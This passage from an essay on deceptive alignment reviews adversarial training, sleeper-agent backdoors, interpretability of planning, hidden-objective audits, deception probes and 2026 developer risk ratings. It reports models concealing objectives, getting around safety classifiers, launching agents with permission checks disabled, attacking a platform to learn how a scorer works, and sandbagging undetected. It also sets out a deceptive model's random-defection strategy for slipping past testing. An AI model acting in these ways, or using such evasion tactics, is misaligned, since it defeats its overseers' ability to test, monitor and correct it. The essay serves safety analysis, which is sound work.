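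Developers would therefore depend mostly on tools for examining networks. These tools would have to show what the model knows about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what goal any internal search serves, and what the model would do in situations that nobody can create. Even this might not be enough for a model that isn't deceptive yet but would become so if it had more information or more time to think. Hubinger concludes that developers are unlikely to get any meaningful guarantee without examining the model's internals in depth.

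*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two ways to use such an overseer. Developers can check the model at intervals, but it might become deceptive between checks and then hide the evidence. They can also train on the overseer's judgement throughout, which might steer the model away from ever becoming deceptive, but could also produce a model that merely passes the check. Hubinger hopes to have the overseer enforce something simple that excludes deception, such as the model ignoring the later consequences of its outputs. MONA removes an incentive to care about those consequences, but a check would still have to establish that the model doesn't care about them.

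### When a clean search would be a guarantee

To claim a limit on the risk, a developer would need an argument that the search would have found a failure in any model whose risk exceeded that limit. The overseer would have to recognise every kind of unacceptable behaviour. The final model would also have to pass the whole search, because training on one failure can introduce another.

Random testing can provide a weaker guarantee if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If a model behaves acceptably in n tests, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(m + n + 1). After a million tests without a failure, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 uses and 50% for a million.

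Hubinger considers a deceptive model that can't tell testing from use and wants to misbehave at least once in use without having misbehaved in any test. Its best policy is to misbehave at random, at a rate that gives it a chance of m/(m + n) of misbehaving at least once in use, where m is the number of uses and n the number of tests. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, it would pass testing only 37% of the time, and would then have only a 1% chance of misbehaving in use. Kosoy's plan for cautious predictors also relied on the model being unable to tell testing from use, but knowing the date could be enough for the model to tell them apart.

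A developer could instead search a larger set that contains every real input but is easier to reason about. If someone proves that nothing in this set makes the model fail, no real input can either. Christiano saw this as the link between adversarial training and formal verification. However, the model must then also behave well in cases that could never arise, and nobody has such a proof for large networks.

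### Redwood's attempt at high reliability

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tested the ordinary adversarial training loop on a project that Christiano had proposed (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character.

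They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages that it wrongly accepted. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rephrased these to make more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury. After each attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

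| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The failures became harder to find, but they did not become measurably rarer. The classifier missed only two injurious continuations in a test of about 100,000 continuations, or about 20 per million. With so few misses, its true miss rate among injurious continuations could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%, so the test could have failed to detect a large change in either direction. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected anything to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, so it also discarded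 about a quarter of the harmless passages. Readers still rated the surviving continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones.

The researchers later judged that they had presented the work too positively. After publication, one of them used the tool for about 40 minutes and found a blatant injury that the classifier accepted. They also found that the classifier had failed to learn most of its adversarial examples. They suspected the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the style of their attacks, which would explain why attacks took longer while random failures stayed the same.

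Some of this was due to choices the researchers would have changed. The contractors mostly submitted borderline injuries, so the classifier trained on few severe ones, and the researchers updated it only once during the final attack. The task also made failure too easy, because a small model can miss an injury by misunderstanding the text. Hacking into a data centre, by contrast, takes a very capable model, and the researchers thought such a model should also be able to learn not to do it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about deceptive alignment, but it does show how a developer could double the effort needed to break a system without making it any safer in ordinary use.

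### Sleeper agents

Unlike the Redwood classifier, the language models studied in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had a deliberately hidden behaviour. Hubinger and a team at Anthropic trained them to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then harmfully. The team then applied standard safety training to test whether it would remove the hidden behaviour.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could persist through all three training methods tested: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples of good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer; and adversarial training. This is understandable for the first two, because if the trigger never appears in the training data, a model that would misbehave on seeing it scores as well as one that wouldn't. Training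 could still have erased the behaviour as a side effect, but in these models it often didn't.

In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model misbehaves every time it sees the real trigger and 10% of the time when it sees something similar. An adversary that doesn't know the trigger finds only the similar inputs. Training on those inputs reduces their failure rate to zero, so the developer's tests no longer find any failures, but the model still misbehaves every time it sees the real trigger.

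A falling failure rate doesn't prove that a hidden behaviour is disappearing. It would be safer for developers to keep some of the failures out of training and treat them as a warning. If a model misbehaves on inputs whose only common feature is a resemblance to some unknown trigger, finding the trigger is more useful than training the model on those inputs.

### Attacking the model's internal activity

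*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports much better results from an adversary that changes the network's internal activity instead of its input text. The findings of *Sleeper Agents* therefore don't mean that hidden behaviours always survive training.

A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose one number inside a network measures how strongly the model has detected its trigger, and the model misbehaves when the number exceeds 5. Ordinary inputs never push it above 1, and nobody knows which text would. An adversary that can add up to 6 to the number directly can cause the misbehaviour without finding that text, and training then teaches the model to answer well even when the number is high. An adversary that could add only 3 could not push the number past 5, so it would find no misbehaviour to train against. The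 limit on the adversary's changes therefore has to be large enough, and nobody knows in advance how large that is.

The researchers used five language models in which others had planted behaviours with secret triggers. When given its trigger, each model would help with harmful requests that it would otherwise answer harmlessly. The researchers tried to remove these behaviours without access to the real triggers, and they approximated the harmful responses using a separate collection of harmful text. On its own, a standard method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another did little or nothing, even with approximate versions of the triggers. Adding an adversary that altered the activity in four of the network's layers during this training greatly reduced the hidden behaviour in all five models, without noticeable side effects.

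This is much better than guessing triggers, and it partly resembles relaxed adversarial training. A pattern of internal activity can represent a class of inputs that nobody can write down. But whoever designs the adversary still has to know roughly what behaviour it should provoke. The researchers knew that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. A developer who suspects deceptive alignment may not know what the model would do if it stopped acting aligned, and a plan carried out over weeks may not resemble any collection of harmful answers.

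The result also covers only these five models, and it doesn't establish that the same treatment would have removed the sleeper agents' behaviour. Turning it into a bound would require showing that the adversary's changes included every internal state a real input could cause, and that the model behaved acceptably in all of them. An adversary that searches by trial and improvement can miss a state even when that state is within its limit.

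### Whether planted flaws are representative

Researchers put all these hidden behaviours into the models on purpose. A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that deception which arose by itself might be easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* trained its models directly to respond to a trigger, so they had practised the harmful behaviour many times. A deceptively aligned model would have to work out for itself, without any practice, when to stop cooperating and what to do next, and a plan that depends on so much reasoning might not survive further training.

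Hubinger and his co-authors answered that they were asking whether safety training would remove a deceptive strategy that a model had already learned, and that they made no claim about how likely a model was to learn one. They also found that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. This would be surprising if the behaviour were only a crude habit, which should be just as persistent in a model that did no such reasoning.

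One hidden behaviour that survives safety training supports the researchers' warning that such training doesn't prove a model harmless. But we can't predict from this what would happen to deception that nobody planted, because the researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning as well as the hidden behaviour.

An unwanted goal could also be harder to remove than a planted habit. Christiano argued in 2018 that gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. By this argument, a malign model can't keep its intelligence in a dormant component and must use the same planning for its ordinary work as it would later use to cause harm. A planted habit might occupy a small part of a network that training can overwrite, whereas the unwanted goal would be tied to planning that the model needs for its ordinary work. The goal might be easier to notice,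 though, since the planning would be active on inputs that developers can study.

In 2025, anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research largely stopped misbehaviour that came from a planted goal, so planted flaws don't always resist training. The same year, an Anthropic model developed broader misalignment from reward hacking. The researchers had told the model how to cheat, but nobody had directly trained it to be misaligned in these broader ways. After ordinary safety training, the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent, much like a sleeper agent whose trigger is the type of task. Hubinger and MacDiarmid discuss this work in the Big Technology Podcast interview *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad*, which also mentions blackmail of fictional chief executives.

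Apollo Research found a different sort of persistence in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that the model sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked about it afterwards, which they hadn't trained it to do. But keeping up a lie within one conversation is weak evidence about whether the tendency would survive more training.

A more direct test would compare two models that misbehave in the same way, one because researchers trained it to and one as a side effect of other training. Researchers could give both the same safety training and measure how much of the misbehaviour remained. If such pairs responded alike across many behaviours and model sizes, experiments on planted flaws would be a much better guide to unintended flaws.

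## Looking inside networks for planning and hidden objectives

A developer could search a network's internal activity for a harmful inner optimiser before it misbehaves. This can only work if networks plan in a form that people can recognise, and if people can then tell what the planning is for. Researchers have made much more progress on recognising plans than on identifying objectives.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

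The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays the game very well. It has about 1.3 million weights and no built-in model of what its moves do. Training rewarded it only for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. But the network solved more levels when researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, which suggested that it used the time to plan.

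*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the plans. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of numbers inside a network. Each layer of this network stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. One probe used those numbers to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself, and similar probes given only the board did far worse.

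The guesses, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A network can store information without using it, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81%, depending on which layer they edited. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels.

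In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan redirected a box as intended about half the time. The rate rose to about 82% when they counted any new direction that didn't obviously get the box stuck as a success. When they forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

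The researchers also explained why the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. When they made it wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. Agents trained with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty did that in place of many of the circling steps. The network had apparently learned during training to gain time for planning. This supports the earlier concern that a network with a memory can get around a limit on computation per step.

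### Does it search for an objective?

To be an inner optimiser, a network must search for plans that score high on an objective it represents. A network can have a plan without doing this. It might produce a single plan and improve it by rules of thumb, without comparing it with another.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network didn't search in this sense. They found no representation of how good each plan was. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't match how much work a standard search algorithm would need to solve the same level.

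The group then studied the network's weights and changed its view. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by about 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by about 10%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41%.

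The researchers then worked out how the network builds a route.

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start a short path segment at each.
2. Other weights extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They extend it in a straight line more readily than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a segment that runs into them and erase it, which leaves room for a different route.
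4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections through which one route suppresses the other, and both stayed active. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 helped the network keep longer paths stable, and the network then solved a 40-by-40-square level after training only on 10-by-10 levels. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

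Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that inner optimisers that act as agents exist. The network evaluates several partial routes at once, raises or lowers their scores, and acts on the one that scores highest. This is a search in any ordinary sense, though it looks nothing like the search algorithms programmers write.

Whether the network represents an objective is less clear. It stores where the targets are, but the fact that boxes belong on them is built into the weights that start and extend the routes. The strength of a route also doesn't include the penalty for each step, and the network's preference for short routes isn't explicitly represented anywhere. It tends to choose them because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths.

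So the claim holds if an objective can be implicit in how a system scores its plans, but not if the system has to store it separately. Demski proposed the explicit representation of goals as one stand-in for an inner optimiser. Someone who checked this network for a stored goal would find the targets but miss the preference for speed, so the stand-in seems unreliable. The network is harmless, though. Its inner objective differs slightly from the base objective, but the network has no information about its own training and so cannot be deceptive.

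### Looking ahead in chess and in language

Larger networks show signs of planning too, though researchers understand them less well. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed that search and studied the network alone, which has 109 million weights. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

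Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. If the output changed a lot, the network needed the information stored there. The square where the network's own second move would land was unusually important for choosing its first. In one layer, patching this square had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also read the second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe identified the move's target square with only 15% accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, so they claim that it looks ahead but not that it searches.

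Even a working planner may not determine what a network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers ranked another move higher, usually a quieter one, even though almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved about 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

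A developer who found a planner and understood its goal would therefore still need to know when the rest of the network acts on its plans. Other parts of the network might block a harmful plan in every test but fail to block it in some other situation.

In language models, the evidence concerns plans that span a few words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if something inside it causes a later word and also makes the preceding words fit that word. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a program that prints the even numbers in order is entirely predictable but plans nothing.

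For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen found features inside Qwen-3 models that represented the coming word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had got it wrong. Of the five model sizes they analysed in this way, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did both. Given a line that ended in "grab it", it chose "rabbit" and wrote a second line that led to that word.

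*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can mislead when used to look for planning. In large models from three families, probes at the end of a couplet's first line could predict the rhyme that would end the second. But when the researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of attempts. The swap had little effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout the second line and didn't use the copy that the probe had found.

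*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. How common planning seems depends partly on the test. But even if it is common, choosing a rhyme is very different from having the kind of inner objective that would make a model deceptive. The aim lasts for one line, and none of these experiments shows a language model comparing plans by an objective that persists across tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

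These agents also plan in written reasoning, which people can read. Hanna and Ameisen worry about planning that never appears in writing, since a model could use it to scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

### An audit for a hidden objective

A model may plan a helpful answer in order to help or in order to pass a test, so finding a plan doesn't reveal the objective behind it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a language model a secret objective and tested whether other people could find it.

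The objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when those ratings are wrong. Reward models are the automatic graders that developers use to train language models. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that such graders supposedly make, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited errors that this second stage had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

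Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it. Three could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features that people can often match to concepts. In a follow-up study, the researchers found that the model could reveal its hidden objective when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to conceal the objective only in its usual role as an assistant.

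This is good evidence that an audit can find an objective that a model conceals. It also suggests that outside auditors need more than chat access to the model, though a comparison of four teams can't separate the effects of access and skill. In one important respect, the audit was easier than a real one. The training data included documents describing the graders' errors, so a team that searched the data could find something close to a written explanation. An objective that arose on its own might leave no such documents.

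The game also used only one model, so we can't estimate from it what share of hidden objectives such an audit would catch, or how often auditors would wrongly report a sinister objective in a harmless model.

### Probes that detect deception

A full audit takes skilled people a long time, but a probe can check every answer with almost no extra computation. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested probes on models with planted triggers. They built each probe from the difference in a model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This required no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. When they compared an input that would make the model misbehave with one that wouldn't, the probe gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that planting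 the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on deception that nobody had directly trained into the model, such as hiding insider trading from its managers. When they set the probes to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

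Some arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, the probe would flag nearly all of the ten deceptive ones, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. People could review the flagged answers if the stakes were high enough, but they would also need a way to recognise the deceptive ones, which might look normal.

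It can also be unclear what a probe detects. The rhyme that Ma and Rui could read at the line break had almost no effect on what most of the models wrote. A probe for deception might react when a model is merely reading or writing about deception. In the Sokoban network, probes gave some weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan. Editing the agent's planned movement through a probe worked 21% of the time at best, whereas editing the path channels directly worked 53% of the time.

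Finally, people have to choose what a probe should detect. A model with an objective its developers hadn't thought of, and no need yet to lie about it, might never set off a deception probe.

### How much a clean result tells us

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective. An audit catches 80% of such models and never flags a harmless one. Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 are harmful, and the audit misses 20 of them. It also passes the 900 harmless ones. So 20 of the 920 models that pass are harmful, and passing the audit lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to about 2.2%.

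That is a large improvement, but it depends on the 80% figure, which the developer can only have measured on planted objectives. Objectives that arise in training may be harder to find, and nobody knows how much harder.

| Share of harmful models that the audit really catches | Chance that a model is harmful after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
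| 0% | 10% |

If the true figure is 20%, the clean result gives the developer very little information, but it looks the same as a clean result from a good audit.

The 80% detection rate would be uncertain even if planted objectives were representative. If auditors had caught eight planted objectives out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the remaining risk from about 6% down to 0.3%. The starting estimate of risk is also a guess. With Carlsmith's estimate of 25% for sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI, the same audit would leave a risk of about 6%.

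A second audit helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If two audits each catch 80% of hidden objectives and their misses are unrelated, together they would reduce a 10% risk to about 0.4%. If both rely on the same probe or the same assumption about how models store goals, the second may add almost nothing. Combining different methods, as the successful teams did in the auditing game, is therefore better than repeating one.

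The catch rate can also fall over time. If developers train a model to satisfy a probe, training may change how the model represents deception instead of making it honest. If that happens, the probe's record on earlier models no longer applies. *AI Deception* counts models that learn to evade interpretability and auditing tools among the field's main unsolved problems. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final check.

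Inspection is still useful. A positive finding can be very strong evidence, especially if editing the suspected objective changes the model's behaviour as predicted. A clean result is also worth having, provided the developer reports it with the catch rate and its source.

### What a guarantee would require

Improving an audit's catch rate would hardly be enough to provide a guarantee. To reduce a 10% risk to one in a million, the audit could miss no more than about nine in every million harmful models. Demonstrating this would require testing it on more than 300,000 planted objectives without a miss, and the result would still apply only to objectives like those.

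The alternative is an argument about the particular network. The developer would first need a definition of a harmful objective that covered every form one could take in a network, including preferences that exist only in the way the network builds its plans. The developer would then have to account for everything in the network that could affect a harmful action. Even in the Sokoban network, which is tiny by current standards, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear meaning, and disrupting the channels outside the plan still made the agent somewhat worse at the game. The developer would have to prove a limit on the influence of such unexplained parts, and the difficulty of doing so is also what restricts compact proofs to very small networks.

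The account would also have to hold for every input. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues are valid only for the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to all inputs. Analysing the weights is therefore the right approach for a guarantee, but the explanation of the Sokoban network is only partial, and that network has about a hundredth as many weights as the chess network. The account would also have to cover every step from the planner to the final output, because the chess puzzles showed that a network can work out one move and play another.

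## What developers claimed about their models in 2026

Nobody can yet give such an account of a large language model, so companies use weaker evidence to decide whether to train and release one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published reasons for many of these decisions. Both relied on tests, monitoring and judgement.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model, describing its abilities, its safeguards and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". For the reasoning, it refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August and makes its argument in eight claims. Four of them bear most directly on inner optimisers:

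- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing about it is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- If a model does have unknown pervasive misalignment, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, for four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its knowledge of how it trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

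None of the eight claims includes a number. The combined strength of four moderate reasons depends on how independent they are. Suppose either of the two stronger reasons alone would lower someone's estimate from 50% to 20%, and either of the two weaker ones would lower it to 30%. All four together would lower it to about 1% if they were independent, but only to about 20% if they all rested on the same observation. The reasons do overlap, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have exposed misalignment in them, and the assessment of the newer models depends on similar tests. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

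Anthropic wrote this argument before it released Opus 5.5, so it also needed evidence about the new model. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits set for it. Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing "still has limits".

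Outside testing did little to support the alignment rating. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research. METR notes that its summary doesn't attempt to assess the model's alignment.

### A better score and a worse rating

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 5 a more favourable rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 24 July, argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose "very low" alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as rating the risk from Opus 5 very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model.

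This kind of argument is only as good as the assessment of the earlier model. If both models had a flaw that the tests couldn't detect, finding nothing new in the later model would not be evidence that the flaw was absent.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, then raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.

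Opus 5.5 has a worse rating than Opus 5, despite its better audit scores, because the incidents made Anthropic less confident in its evidence about all its models. Anthropic was right to change the rating, but the change suggests that it had allowed too little for surprises in July.

Readers also can't tell how large the change was, because "low" doesn't specify a probability. Across ten releases with independent risks, the total risk would be about 1% if "low" means one in 1,000 per model, and about 18% if it means one in 50. The two ratings are easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the risk as "low" when the full assessment gave it as "very low".

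The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes how the model behaved during real work inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, it took actions such as working around a safety classifier or starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal, and found no long-term strategic deception. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs, counting only those the monitors caught. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

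Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed, but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. This is a fair criticism of any rating without a stated rule linking it to the test results. The form of the claim had changed little since Anthropic (2025) described the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible".

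### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as happening while a model was trying to complete a task. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

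The agents may simply have been pursuing the score, which would explain their interest in the scorer, since understanding it could help them score well. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, so a model that seeks high scores has learned something very close to the base objective. The fault would then lie in what the developers rewarded, which would make this an outer alignment problem.

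Alternatively, the agents' inner objective may have differed from the base objective. A score changes the model's weights during training, but normally not during an evaluation. An agent that still pursues the score in an evaluation has learned to pursue something that was correlated with reward in training, much as the CoinRun agents learned to pursue the end of the level. The agents could also have learned to investigate graders for its own sake, rather than for the score, if understanding the grader often increased their reward in training.

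Pursuit of the score seems the simpler explanation, but METR's finding fits both. An experiment in a sealed environment might help distinguish them. If developers told the agents exactly how the scorer worked, agents that wanted a high score would have less reason to attack, while agents that had learned to investigate graders might carry on. Even if some did carry on, a simple habit could explain the behaviour without an inner optimiser, as with CoinRun.

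The evidence about motives is also limited. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said there were no good approaches for understanding the aims of many agents working together.

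Whatever the motive, the incident is a reason to trust pre-deployment tests less. An agent that learns how a scorer works may raise its score without becoming safer or more capable, in which case the score no longer measures what the developers wanted to know. The attack also took place during a test, so developers can't assume that a model does no harm before its release.

Tests can also miss failures that appear in longer work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model that OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. As with adversarial training, the new tests address failures that somebody has already found.

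### Decisions to pause, release and withhold

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by tightening its controls on training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

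On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

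This compares two models but doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. Even if Astra had received no flags, 54,000 tasks would show only that serious failures probably occurred in fewer than one in 18,000 tasks of the same kind.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which complicates the comparison. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

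If Sol and Astra each misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks, and the detector flagged 80 of Sol's failures but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would have half as many flags without being better aligned. Nothing indicates that this happened. The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and other evaluations also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries. But the comparison would be much more informative if readers knew what share of each model's failures the detector caught. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

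On 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

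As with inspection, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Heuristic evidence can therefore be a good reason to withhold a model, but it can't guarantee that a model is safe to release.

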